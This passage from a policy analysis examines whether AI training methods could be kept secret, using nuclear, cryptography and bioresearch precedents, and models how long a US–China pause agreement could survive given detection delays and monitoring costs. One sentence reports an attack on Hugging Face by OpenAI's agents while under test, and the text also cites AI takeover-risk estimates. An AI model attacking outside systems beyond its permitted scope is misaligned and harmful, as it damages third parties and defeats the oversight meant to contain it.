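How quickly a theft is discovered matters as much as the chance of discovering it. Google took 19 months to discover Ding's copying, while Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that open models were only about three months behind closed ones on average. Punishment may deter later thefts, but a competitor that has already learned a method will still know it.

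Defenders reply that the controls are meant mainly to prevent transfers, not to catch people. A company that wants to keep exporting has to employ people who know the rules, and these people stop many transfers before they happen. Two cases are good evidence for this. As soon as Witherspoon decided that the data were controlled, her university took Dai off the project, and the case reached court because Roth ignored her. In October 2022 the United States barred its citizens and residents from supporting advanced chip factories in China without a licence. Within days ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-printing machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers there, so no investigator had to monitor what those engineers said.

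Sanctions such as those on MiraclePlus extend the deterrent to investors, who may now ask where a founder's technology came from. Ding's case also suggests that controls can slow a thief down. He secretly copied documents for almost a year and still had to raise money and build a supercomputer before they were of much use.

This defence is strongest for companies with a lot to lose and for knowledge that fills thousands of pages, such as a chip design or the software for a large cluster. It is weak for a covert state project, which has no export business to protect. It is also weak for methods that a person can remember, such as DeepSeek's scoring rule for reinforcement learning, because a licensing office could not have stopped staff who were free to change jobs from taking that rule with them.

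Licensing would still be worth including in an agreement that already limits chips. Governments would learn which foreign staff have access to the most detailed know-how, and companies would have a reason to keep records that inspectors could later use. Drafters would have to decide whether to keep the exemption for published information. If they do, any laboratory could legally give a restricted method to everyone by publishing it, but if they don't, governments would have to tell private researchers what they may not publish.

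## Imposing secrecy on private research

American officials have used measures ranging from criminal law to polite requests to keep private research from being published. The table lists their main tools from strongest to weakest.

| Tool | Whose research it covers | How secrecy begins |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act | Anyone's, if it concerns nuclear weapons or nuclear materials | Automatically |
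| Invention Secrecy Act | That of anyone who applies for an American patent | The Patent Office issues an order at an agency's request |
| Classification by executive order | Work that the government owns, pays for or controls | An authorised official decides |
| Conditions on grants | Work by researchers who accept the money | The agency writes them into the grant |
| Voluntary review | Work by researchers who agree to take part | The author sends in a paper and follows the advice |

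None of these tools lets the US government order a private AI laboratory to keep a training method secret, unless the laboratory applies for a patent on it or developed it for the government. The government would need a new law to get that power, and the obvious model is the Atomic Energy Act.

### Restricted Data

Senator Brien McMahon introduced the first draft of the Atomic Energy Act in December 1945. According to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*, the draft would have left basic nuclear science unrestricted and controlled only "related technical information". Nobody could find a workable way to separate the two. News of Soviet atomic spying broke early in 1946, and Congress decided to control nearly all nuclear information.

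The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a category called Restricted Data, which covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", as well as data on producing fissionable material and using it to generate power. A new Act in 1954 added weapon design to the definition and let private companies use some of the data to develop nuclear energy.

Quist points out that the rule on Restricted Data has two features that no other American secrecy rule has. First, information that fits the definition is Restricted Data from the moment somebody produces it, without an official having to decide so. Lawyers therefore call it "born secret", and officials can decide only whether to release it. Second, the rule applies no matter who produced the information or who paid for the work. Anyone who passes it on intending to harm the United States or help another country can go to prison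 for life, and the government can ask a court to block publication in advance.

Ordinary classification is much narrower. An official has to decide about each item, and the government has to own or control the information. President Carter's 1978 order, quoted in *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (House Committee on Government Operations, 1980), ruled out classifying private research that used no classified information, unless the government acquired an interest in it. Later presidents have kept a similar limit.

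The Act's breadth worried scientists from the start. Officials released little in the early years, so researchers often couldn't tell what they were allowed to publish or even discuss. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which administered the Act, later relaxed the rule for new ways of separating uranium isotopes. Researchers could work openly on most of them until a method showed a reasonable chance of separating useful quantities, at which point information about it became classified.

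A law on AI could copy that exception by leaving a training method unrestricted until a large training run showed that it worked. But by then, dozens of people might know the method, and the small experiments behind it might already be published.

### Centrifuges and lasers

The AEC had good reason to treat centrifuges more strictly than other methods. A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning it so fast that the heavier isotope moves outwards, and it needs far less space and electricity than the method the United States used at the time. The National Security Archive's *Early Atomic Energy Commission Studies Show Concern over Gas Centrifuge Proliferation risk* (2012) quotes an AEC contractor's report that "it would not be too difficult" to build a small secret plant.

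The secrecy came late. Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer, had helped the Soviet Union develop an efficient centrifuge while a prisoner there. He rebuilt it at the University of Virginia between 1958 and 1960, and the university's report on the work was unclassified. German and Dutch engineers were also developing centrifuges without controls. According to the National Security Archive, the AEC feared their uncontrolled work would make American secrecy irrelevant.

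Washington asked its allies to classify their centrifuge work too. Burr writes in *The United States and Gas Centrifuge Technology* that an understanding with Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands has been in effect since 1960. In 1967, the Atomic Energy Commission stopped American companies from developing centrifuges with their own money. The loss from stopping them is hard to estimate because nobody knows what those companies would have achieved.

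The understanding failed after 15 years. A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist who worked for a subcontractor of the European centrifuge consortium, went home in December 1975 with the consortium's designs and the names of its suppliers. Even with the designs, Pakistan did not produce uranium for weapons until the 1980s, because its engineers had to obtain special steel and learn to make rotors that did not break. Khan's network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

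The clearest use of the Act against private research involved Silex Systems, an Australian company that had developed a way to enrich uranium with lasers. According to the Federation of American Scientists, a group that tracks government secrecy, the US Department of Energy decided in 2001 that the process contained "privately-generated Restricted Data". The department had taken over the AEC's secrecy powers. Silex had little reason to resist, because Australia had already agreed by treaty to protect the technology and the company wanted American partners.

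No other country is publicly known to have copied the process. This is weak evidence that the secrecy works, because nobody has opened a commercial plant using the process, so foreign governments may have seen little reason to steal it.

### *United States v. The Progressive*

The only court test of the born-secret rule against a publisher involved *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly with a circulation of about 40,000. In 1978 its editors asked Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, to write about the secrecy around American bomb production. Morland had no security clearance, but he worked out the main idea of the hydrogen bomb from published articles, factory visits and interviews. The idea is to use X-rays from an ordinary atomic bomb to compress a separate package of fusion fuel.

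The editors sent the article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. The department replied that parts of it were Restricted Data, and when the editors refused to remove them, the government sued. Morland and the editors turned down security clearances because they would have had to promise secrecy. Their lawyers accepted clearances and attended the closed hearings, but were forbidden to tell their clients what they had heard.

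In March 1979 Judge Robert Warren stopped the magazine from printing the disputed parts. He thought the article might help a medium-sized country develop a hydrogen bomb faster, though he did not think it would let anyone build one at home. He also reasoned that wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously damage free speech, while wrongly letting it publish could contribute to a nuclear war.

While the magazine appealed, others found the same information. In May a researcher working for the defence discovered a report with details of hydrogen bomb design on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had declassified it by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer with an interest in nuclear weapons, set out his own version of the secret in a letter to a senator. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter on 16 September. The government dropped the case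 the next day, and Morland's article appeared in the November issue.

No appeal court ruled on the case, so nobody knows whether the born-secret rule is constitutional. Warren's order held back the article for six months. The design had stayed out of public view since 1951, but by 1979 the Soviet Union, Britain, China and France had all tested hydrogen bombs, so secrecy had evidently worked much better against journalists than against governments with their own laboratories.

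### Secrecy orders on patents

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 also covers private researchers, but only if they apply for a patent. The Patent Office shows applications in sensitive fields to the defence agencies. If an agency believes publication would be "detrimental to the national security", the office must withhold the patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. An order lasts a year, but the agency can have it renewed indefinitely. An inventor who violates the order can lose the patent and go to prison for up to two years.

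Patent Office figures published by Aftergood in *Invention Secrecy Activity* show 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of September 2024. The office issued 356 new orders that year, nearly three times as many as the year before. *Your patent sucks*, an online talk about the orders, puts the total a year later at 6,543, more than the 6,149 a House committee counted in 1958.

Most secrecy orders concern inventions that the military paid for. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (2026), a law review article, stresses that private inventors are also subject to them. Officials call the orders imposed on private inventors "John Doe" orders. These made up 76 of the 674 orders issued in the five years to 2024, or about one in nine, according to Aftergood's figures. The Federation of American Scientists considers them constitutionally suspect because they stop private citizens from speaking.

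The House Committee on Government Operations found in 1980 that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was appropriate. Inventors have a right to compensation, but by then they had filed only 29 administrative claims with the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders. The department had rejected ten and settled eight, five of those only after the inventor sued.

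One of the committee's examples shows how a secrecy order can outlast its purpose. In 1963 the Patent Office imposed secrecy on a Michigan company's radar-absorbing tiles, which were used on the F-111 aircraft. Because the tiles themselves were secret, the company could not throw away the scrap. By 1970 it had 12 tonnes to destroy, and the Air Force faced a bill of about $650,000 for disposing of all such waste. The Air Force then declassified the tiles, but the secrecy order stayed in force until 1975. The inventors received their patent in 1976, more than 12 years after the order. The company had meanwhile told the Air Force that the tiles would be ideal for some civilian uses.

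Outsiders cannot judge how much knowledge the orders have kept from other countries, because most of the inventions remain secret. The Act would achieve little for AI in any case. A company can avoid it by not applying for a patent, and a laboratory can protect a training method by keeping it as a trade secret. A researcher can also put a paper online before any agency knows about it.

### Cryptography from 1977 to 1982

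Cryptography resembles AI research more closely than nuclear physics does, because people could test ideas on ordinary computers and businesses wanted the results. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, dominated the field until the 1970s. Then Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman at Stanford, and soon afterwards three researchers at MIT, published ways for strangers to communicate in code without first sharing a secret key.

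In July 1977, J. A. Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, warning that publishing cryptography research might violate export regulations. Journalists discovered that he worked for the NSA. Hellman still spoke at a conference that October, but on the advice of Stanford's lawyers he presented his students' papers himself, because a tenured professor had less to lose.

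The following April the Patent Office sent a secrecy order to George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee who had applied for a patent on an encryption device. Four inventors in Seattle also received a secrecy order, for a cheap telephone scrambler. Davida's university protested publicly, and the government lifted his order within seven weeks. It lifted the Seattle inventors' order in October.

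Admiral Bobby Ray Inman, the NSA's director, wanted a law that would let the government restrict some cryptographic publications, but he could not get enough political support. In 1981 a committee of academics and NSA staff instead recommended a voluntary system, in which authors would send the NSA their papers before publication and the agency would suggest changes. Davida sat on the committee and voted against the plan.

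Some researchers took part, and the system lasted for about a decade. It gave the agency no way to stop an author, or anyone else with a copy, from publishing against its wishes. In 1989 the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper on encryption by Ralph Merkle, one of Hellman's former students. Somebody passed a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer, who posted it on the internet.

The system did fairly little harm to science, because it was voluntary and the secrecy orders were short-lived. It also had little benefit, because the essential ideas were public before the NSA tried to control the field, and by the 1990s banks and software companies needed strong encryption.

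Secrecy inside a government laboratory had not kept the method from others for much longer. In 1973, Clifford Cocks of GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, had found essentially the same method that the MIT researchers later found. GCHQ told nobody outside the intelligence services until 1997, but the MIT team found the method independently only four years after Cocks. Other researchers could also rediscover a good idea that an AI laboratory hides, and many more people are looking for better training methods now than were working on cryptography then.

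### The 1985 directive on fundamental research

In January 1982 Inman, by then deputy director of the CIA, told a scientific meeting that researchers in other fields, such as computer software and lasers, should also accept review before publication. He warned that if they refused, public anger about technology lost to the Soviet Union might lead to harsher laws.

A National Academy of Sciences committee led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, reported that the Soviet Union was acquiring a lot of American technology, but that very little of it came from open university research. The committee argued that the United States would gain more security by staying ahead than by hiding basic research.

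President Reagan largely adopted this view in September 1985 in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive states that, "to the maximum extent possible, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted". An agency that wants to keep research secret has to classify it, and should decide whether to do so before awarding the funding. Later administrations have reaffirmed the policy, and the export rules exempt fundamental research, which they define in much the same way.

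The directive spares universities a grey area in which officials object to the publication of unclassified research, but it does not keep any knowledge secret. It is a presidential policy, so a president could withdraw it without Congress. Withdrawing it would let agencies attach more conditions to grants, but would give them no new power over researchers who use their own or their company's money.

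### The bird flu papers

Grant conditions faced their hardest test in 2011. Two teams funded by the US National Institutes of Health had made forms of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led the team in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka the one at the University of Wisconsin-Madison. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it.

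That December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* print the conclusions without the methods. The board had no power to enforce this, and nobody managed to set up the system its plan required for sending the full papers to scientists and health officials who needed them. Fouchier had already announced his main result at a conference in Malta in September, so other virologists knew the experiment could work.

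In January 2012 the researchers agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. In March the board reviewed revised versions of the papers and reversed its recommendation, unanimously for Kawaoka's and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published the first in May and *Science* the second in June, so the board's original recommendation delayed the details by about five or six months. Nobody is publicly known to have misused the details.

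The Dutch government used a stronger tool, export controls. H5N1 was on the European export control list, and officials told Fouchier that sending his manuscript to an American journal counted as exporting controlled technology. He applied for a licence under protest and received it in April 2012. His employer, the Erasmus Medical Center, went to court to argue that he had never needed one.

In September 2013 a district court in Haarlem ruled for the government, holding that Fouchier's work did not qualify for the exemption for basic research because he had a practical aim, to find out how the virus could become airborne. An appeal court set the decision aside in 2015 on procedural grounds, so it is not a firm precedent. If other courts followed the district court's reasoning, most research on training methods would not qualify for the exemption either, since it usually aims to make a model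 cheaper or more capable. A European government would still have to add those methods to the control list before the controls applied to them.

### Could Congress classify AI research?

No American official appears to have proposed making AI research born secret. Senator Josh Hawley's bill of January 2025 would have banned Americans from exporting AI technology to China and from doing AI research with Chinese institutions, while the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged companies to release open models. The White House accord of September 2026 does not cover what laboratories may publish.

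*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (Mark, 2025) is the fullest legal analysis, though its publisher calls it a starting point. Aaron Scher of MIRI supervised the paper. Mark expects courts to protect training algorithms as speech because people write, read and discuss them. This argument follows the withdrawn *Bernstein* ruling on encryption code, and Mark doubts that the argument extends to model weights.

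If training algorithms are speech, a ban on publishing them is a prior restraint. The Supreme Court made such restraints very hard to justify in 1971, when it let newspapers print the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. One justice wrote that the government could block publication only if it would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. Mark thinks that a ban on AI research could meet this standard only with hard evidence of danger, and that in 2025 there was no evidence comparable to the known effects of nuclear weapons.

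The government would have more evidence of danger to show a judge today, including the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. But that attack came from a model under test, and the government would have to prove that publishing a particular method leads directly to harm. A paper on a better optimizer could lead to disaster only if somebody trained a model with it and then lost control of the model or misused it. Still, Judge Warren accepted a fairly indirect danger as sufficient in the *Progressive* case, and judges often defer to the government on national security.

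A narrower law might more easily survive a court challenge. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on teaching designated terrorist groups certain skills, even peaceful ones, without proof that an attack was imminent. Mark uses the case to defend limits on releasing dangerous models. By the same reasoning, Congress might be able to forbid people to help named foreign laboratories, though people could still publish their research openly.

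Congress would have to act in either case, because no agency now has clear authority to classify private AI research. An agency that then wrote detailed rules under the normal procedure could need 90 days for White House review of its draft, 60 for public comment and another 90 for a second review. If methods become three times as efficient each year, their efficiency would double in those eight months. Mark therefore wants Congress to exempt AI rules from much of this procedure.

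A born-secret law would avoid the delay because it would cover a new method from the day of its discovery. But Congress would have to define what the law covers, and McMahon's problem would be worse than in 1946 because training methods carry over easily from one field to another. Under a broad definition, an engineer who found a better optimizer while training a medical model could commit a crime by describing it to a colleague who lacked a clearance.

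The Chinese government would face fewer legal obstacles than the American government. China's state secrets law covers science and technology, and no independent court is likely to stop the government from applying it to a private company. If an agreement required both countries to keep certain methods secret, China could probably impose the duty within weeks, while court challenges to the American requirement could last years.

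### What made nuclear secrecy possible

The most successful case of nuclear secrecy was not required by law. In 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, began asking colleagues to stop publishing on uranium fission so that Nazi Germany would not learn from their results. According to Quist, the first attempt failed, partly because of difficulties in communicating with Frédéric Joliot, who led the research in France. The Americans tried again in 1940, when a committee under the physicist Gregory Breit reviewed papers before publication and sent sensitive ones only to a few researchers. Researchers could still claim credit for their discoveries, because the journals would eventually print each paper with its original date.

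One of the withheld papers showed that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists had also measured this but got the wrong answer, so they turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. If they had read the American result, they might have corrected their error. Secrecy therefore probably slowed the German programme for years and did little harm to science, although the missing papers helped to alert Flerov.

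Szilard had to persuade only a few dozen people and a handful of journal editors to withhold results, and most of them feared the same enemy. AI has tens of thousands of researchers, in countries and companies that compete with each other. Some companies publish as a business strategy, as DeepSeek did with R1, and one such company can make the secrecy of all the others ineffective, as one French laboratory could in 1939.

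After World War II, the US government could keep nuclear secrets because it employed or paid nearly everyone who knew them. It could require a clearance to enter the laboratory, and weapons designers had no private customers to work for. AI research, by contrast, depends on private money. Companies guard their best methods for commercial reasons, which probably keeps more AI know-how secret today than any law does. But they keep these secrets only as long as it is profitable, and they have an equally strong reason to hire their competitors' staff, who bring know-how with them.

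The third advantage was that building a bomb also required nuclear material. A reader who understood every word of Morland's article still had no plutonium, so each leak did the United States less harm. In AI, a reader can try most training methods on a few chips and can rent many more. A strict limit on chips would partly recreate the nuclear situation, because a leaked method would be of little use to someone who could not assemble a large cluster, either legally or in secret. The limit would not address methods that make small clusters more useful.

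### Secrets that inspectors may not see

Secrecy can also hinder the agreement it is meant to support. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 stopped the United States from sharing Restricted Data even with Britain, whose scientists had helped build the bomb. The 1954 Act barred most exchanges with other countries until there were effective international safeguards. But inspectors may need some of the secret information to run those safeguards, and Congress had to let officials declassify data for that purpose.

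A similar law on AI would clash with MIRI's draft treaty, under which Chinese inspectors would read American laboratories' training code before a large run. Under a born-secret law, showing them the code could be a crime. Congress would have to write in an exception for inspectors, which would give a rival state the methods the law was meant to protect. Automated code review that reports only its findings would ease this conflict.

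Classification would also remove evidence that foreign governments can gather without inspections. They now learn a good deal from papers, job advertisements, conference talks and staff who change employers. If the United States moved its frontier research into classified facilities, Chinese analysts would lose most of this evidence and could not tell whether a laboratory had stopped its research or only stopped disclosing it. American analysts would have the same problem if China did the same.

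Whistleblowers would face the greatest risk from a secrecy law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. The draft treaty protects staff who report violations, but under such a law an engineer who described a forbidden experiment to an international inspector could receive a long prison sentence. Governments that want both secrecy and inspection would have to legalize such reports before the secrecy law took effect, because an engineer unsure of the rules will probably say nothing.

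## Estimating how long an agreement can hold

Some forbidden research would get past inspectors, licensing offices and secrecy laws. An agreement would not necessarily fail at once, because a country needs time to turn a secret advance into an advantage. A rival that finds out early enough can restart its own research and keep its position.

The response window is the time a state has to act on a rival's secret advance before losing its position. It starts when the rival breaks the agreement, so slow detection leaves less time to respond. Suppose inspectors need eight months to discover a secret project and the state's own laboratories need two more to resume work. That ten-month response is soon enough if the rival needs 12 months to overtake, but a month too late if it needs nine.

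Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models how this window changes while a leading country and a follower both pause.

### Six months behind, twelve months to catch up

In Gan's model, the follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the knowledge that reaches it from the leader:

follower's speed = a × e^(γt) × φ(F)/φ(0) + δ × gap.

The first term represents the follower's own research. Its initial speed is set by a, e^(γt) is the growth in the follower's research capacity after t months, and φ(F)/φ(0) is how much its AI systems speed up the work once they reach capability F. The second term represents diffusion, which closes a share δ of the capability gap each month and stops if the follower overtakes the leader.

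In a simplified case, the follower's own research runs at a constant speed. The leader is six units ahead, and both countries advance by one unit a month. The follower gets 0.8 of its monthly unit from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. If the leader halts, the follower learns less from it each month as the gap narrows. The follower covers the first three units in about four months and the last three in about eight. The leader therefore stays ahead for about 12 months, rather than the six it would take the follower to catch up at its original speed.

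The general formula for this case is

months to catch up = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ,

where u is diffusion's contribution divided by that of the follower's own research at the moment the leader halts. In the example, u is about 4 and δ about 0.13. A follower that had kept pace entirely through its own research would catch up in six months, because its progress would not slow as the gap closed.

### Why the window shrinks during a pause

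Both countries stop capability research during the pause but keep building data centres. As in Gan's model of a single laboratory, compute doubles every six months and research speed rises with its square root, so after each year of the pause a secret research programme could start twice as fast. The capability gap stays the same, but the follower would need less time to close it:

| Months into the pause | Months the follower would need to catch up |
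|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 |
| 6 | 10.3 |
| 12 | 8.6 |
| 18 | 7.1 |
| 24 | 5.7 |

Inspectors who took ten months to discover a secret programme would be in time at the start of the pause but too late a year later. A treaty would therefore need to require faster detection as the pause goes on.

If the stock of chips stopped growing, γ would be zero and this cause of shrinkage would disappear, so a cap on chips would give governments more time to respond.

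### The price of deterrence

Gan then asks whether two governments would accept such a pause and keep to it. He gives each possible outcome a value, the same for both countries:

| Outcome for one country | Value |
|---|---|
| It advances secretly and the rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both countries pause | 2.5 |
| Both countries race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival advances | 0.6 |

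Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does. Monitoring can change this because cheating that is discovered in time leads to a race worth 1.0, while undiscovered cheating is worth 3.2. If the chance of timely discovery is p, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2p on average. To make this less than the 2.5 from cooperation, monitoring has to catch only about a third of secret advances in time (p above 32%).

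In the model, findings arrive at random at an average rate of m a month. The chance of at least one within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). With a 12-month window, a rate of 0.032, or one finding every 31 months, gives the required 32%. A shorter window requires a higher rate, and monitoring reduces the value of cooperation to each country by 27m. Since cooperation is worth only 1.5 more than racing before monitoring is counted, neither country will accept a rate above 0.056. The window must therefore be at least 6.9 months, and it falls below that length at month 18.9.

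Until then, cooperation is "supportable", meaning that both countries gain by joining and neither gains by cheating. They might still race if each expects the other to. This is a low standard of deterrence, because a country that did cheat would succeed 68% of the time. Reducing that to 10% at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring and cost over three times what either country gains from cooperating.

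Gan's dates vary widely with the inputs:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never, even at the start |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
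| The countries are equal, and a 12-month lead is decisive | 12.4 |
| The follower is six months behind but has the leader's compute and relies only on its own research | Never, even at the start |

Matched safety research helps because it makes cooperation safer and therefore more valuable. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, it cuts catastrophe risk by about a third. With cheap monitoring, cooperation does not break down at month 31.8, because the follower would need more than the remaining 4.2 months to catch up. The leader therefore restarts on schedule before a secret advance could succeed.

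### How much weight the dates can bear

Gan assumed the inputs for a scenario and did not estimate them from data. The six-month lag and 12-month catch-up time follow judgments by the AI Futures Project. Gan chose δ and a to reproduce those two figures. With these values, diffusion accounts for 81% of the follower's initial progress, a share nobody has measured. He also chose the monitoring cost and the values that governments place on survival and control.

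The risk figures have a similar origin. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* gives, "for the sake of example", a 75% chance of an AI takeover at full speed and 40% under strict regulation. Gan uses these figures to simulate risk but uses lower ones in the game, with a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race and 10% if both pause.

When he puts the simulated risks into the game instead, cooperation can be sustained only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. A race at the start would carry an 80% risk of catastrophe, so a leader that caught the follower cheating would rather keep waiting than restart. The follower would know this, so it would have no reason to fear being caught. If full-speed development carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, cooperation is worth so little that it ends at month 0.1.

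In the model, being overtaken also counts as a strategic defeat. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader restarts after 36 months and still reaches the final capability level first. The window therefore matters only if a temporary lead is valuable, for example because a country could use it to attack.

The estimates in months are therefore a poor basis for setting a treaty's duration. The direction of the effect is more reliable, because it follows from growing compute and appears in every case Gan tests that has a window.

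### Progress stored up during a pause

Gan's model includes the chips that accumulate during a pause but leaves out what engineers would learn about using them. The AI Futures Project warns that if a pause requires companies to use all their compute to serve customers, they might generate training data ahead of time, and people would keep finding ways to run models more efficiently. Safety research and undetected small experiments would also add to this knowledge.

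Suppose a pause lasts three years and small experiments make training methods 1.57 times as efficient each year, the rate that Patel and Han measured in small runs. By the end of the pause, a laboratory can get 3.9 times as much out of each chip. If methods would otherwise have improved threefold a year, the laboratory has made 15 months' worth of ordinary progress, so the pause has delayed its methods by only 21 months.

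If compute has also doubled every six months, the laboratory has 64 times as much. With better methods and more chips, its first large training run after the pause is equivalent to using about 250 times as much compute as its last one before. For comparison, GPT-4 took roughly 67 times as much compute to train as GPT-3. If the agreement had frozen the number of chips, only the 3.9-fold gain from better methods would remain.

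Stored-up methods would also shorten the response window before the pause ends. If they speed up research as much as the equivalent number of extra chips would, a 1.57-fold yearly gain brings Gan's date forward from month 18.9 to about month 14. This would happen even if the follower had learned the methods legally.

The end of the pause is also dangerous because each government would know that the other was about to use several years of untested ideas at once, and might want to start first. An agreement could spread out the use of these ideas by raising the permitted size of training runs in steps, with tests after each step.

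### When the goal is close

Governments may also lose interest in restraint because they think the race is nearly over. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?* (2026), by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, models two states competing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. In the first stage, each state decides how much to oversee its own AI industry beyond what its domestic policy requires. In the second stage, the states repeatedly choose to comply, race openly or cheat in secret, until AGI arrives.

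Sytsma and Moon find that verification deters cheating less as AGI appears to get closer, because less time remains to punish it. Suppose a state gains five points by cheating and loses one point for each month it is punished. Cheating would leave it worse off if AGI were a year away, but better off if AGI were three months away. An algorithmic breakthrough could therefore undermine an agreement that nobody had broken, by convincing both governments that AGI was near.

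Fear of catastrophe deters some cheating, since a state that causes a disaster would suffer from it too. But it does not deter a state that cheats to reach AGI first, so the other side still has to be able to detect that cheating. RAND suggests tying a state's position after AGI to its conduct beforehand. For example, governments might promise a share of the benefits only to states that complied. A state that had won the race could probably ignore such a promise, which is a reason to set up the arrangement early, while other states can still enforce it.

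The first stage of the model also matters for algorithms, because a government that does not know what its own laboratories are doing cannot prove to a rival that they are complying. Sytsma and Moon therefore regard compute registers, licensing, audits and incident reports as part of national security.

The state that finds transparency more burdensome determines whether restraint is feasible. RAND therefore suggests that a government consider helping its rival build oversight, through technical assistance or shared monitoring systems. Otherwise, both states might prefer restraint but fail to achieve it because one doubts that the other will ever make its actions verifiable.

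### Warning instead of limits

The monitoring cost in Gan's model covers only resources such as inspectors' salaries and equipment, not the secrets a rival could learn from inspections. If governments also counted lost secrets, they would agree to less monitoring, and cooperation in the model would end sooner.

An August 2026 article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on security policy, describes how this problem affected the nuclear test ban talks of 1963. The Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Inspections were needed because instruments could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, but they also gave each side a chance to spy. The treaty signed that year did not ban underground tests.

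The article proposes a more modest bargain for AI, in which the United States and China warn each other of large training runs but do not limit AI capabilities. Each country would declare any run above a certain size in advance and let a joint technical body monitor it. Only undeclared runs above that size would be illegal. Both countries could keep developing AI, with less risk of surprise.

Such a bargain suits rivals who doubt that a small lead would last. A country that expects its lead to become permanent has little reason to give warning, although the country behind would welcome it. The bargain also gives little warning of better methods, because a rival learns from a declaration only when a large run will start, and the laboratory may have found the method it uses months earlier in experiments below the threshold.

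Even limited monitoring can reveal more than the parties intended. The War on the Rocks article warns that repeated compliance reports could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, especially if analysts combine them with satellite images, hiring data and publications. A rival could also store the reports and analyse them later with stronger AI. The article therefore recommends technical safeguards that let the inspected country check what inspectors collected and kept, but it says it is conjecture whether these safeguards would work against a determined state.

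### Plan A's open laboratories

*AI 2040*, published by the AI Futures Project in July 2026, proposes giving up most secrecy. It sets out a scenario called Plan A, which the group presents as a recommendation, not a prediction. In this scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development at the level of top human experts in 2035 and resume it in 2040.

The *AI 2040 transparency plan* explains how research would become visible to the American and Chinese governments and the public. Training runs and experiments would take place only in special research data centres, where auditors from both countries and monitoring devices would make sure that every company logged its work. The logs would go into two internal databases. No person could directly view the first, which would hold model weights, some training data and other sensitive material. The second would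 hold everything else, including code, prompts and the written reasoning of AI systems.

Anyone could request material from the second database, and anything that left the site would also go into a public record. Members of the public could buy compute there and run experiments on unfinished models.

To protect the weights, the plan limits outgoing data to about one megabyte a second. At that speed, a thief using the whole connection would need around 12 days to send out a one-terabyte model, but only a fraction of a second to send a description of a training method. Twelve days is not long, so the protection also depends on somebody noticing the theft in the public record.

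The plan compares total transparency with three alternatives. It describes its estimates of how much algorithmic progress would leak as very rough guesses by people who are not security experts.

| Option | Who could see the research | Share of algorithmic progress that would leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | Everyone | 67% |
| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors on site, with redacted reports for others | 47% |
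| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors who may not leave the site or communicate with anyone outside | 14% |
| Ban on compute-intensive research | Nobody, since no such research takes place | Not applicable |

The AI Futures Project accepts the leaks because it worries more about bad regulation than about covert projects. Outside experts could check companies' safety claims, and anyone cheating would find it harder to predict what thousands of people might notice in the logs than to deceive a few auditors. A company would also have less reason to look for a better method if its competitors would get it immediately, though it might still want the few weeks' head start from understanding the method first.

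Openness could lengthen or shorten the response window. It would reduce monitoring costs, which extends cooperation in Gan's model, but it would also spread methods faster and make the two countries more alike, which shortens cooperation. If the countries were equal, a 12-month lead were decisive, and compute kept doubling every six months, Gan's formula implies that a five-year pause would hold only if monitoring costs fell to about a thirteenth of his baseline.

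Published methods would also help covert projects. The group's main answer is to prevent new methods from being developed, but it concedes in *Our response to Seb Krier on Plan A* that limits on algorithmic progress are harder to set up as tradable quotas than some of its other proposals.

If the agreement collapsed, the two countries would destroy the compute they had added since signing it. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, describes two ways to do this. Each country could hold a kill switch for the other's new chips, or each could build its new data centres in a third country where the rival could destroy them without starting a world war. The United States might build in Mongolia, for example, and China in Canada. Destroying the added compute would restore much of the response window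 lost to compute growth, but both countries could still use five years of published research on their remaining chips.
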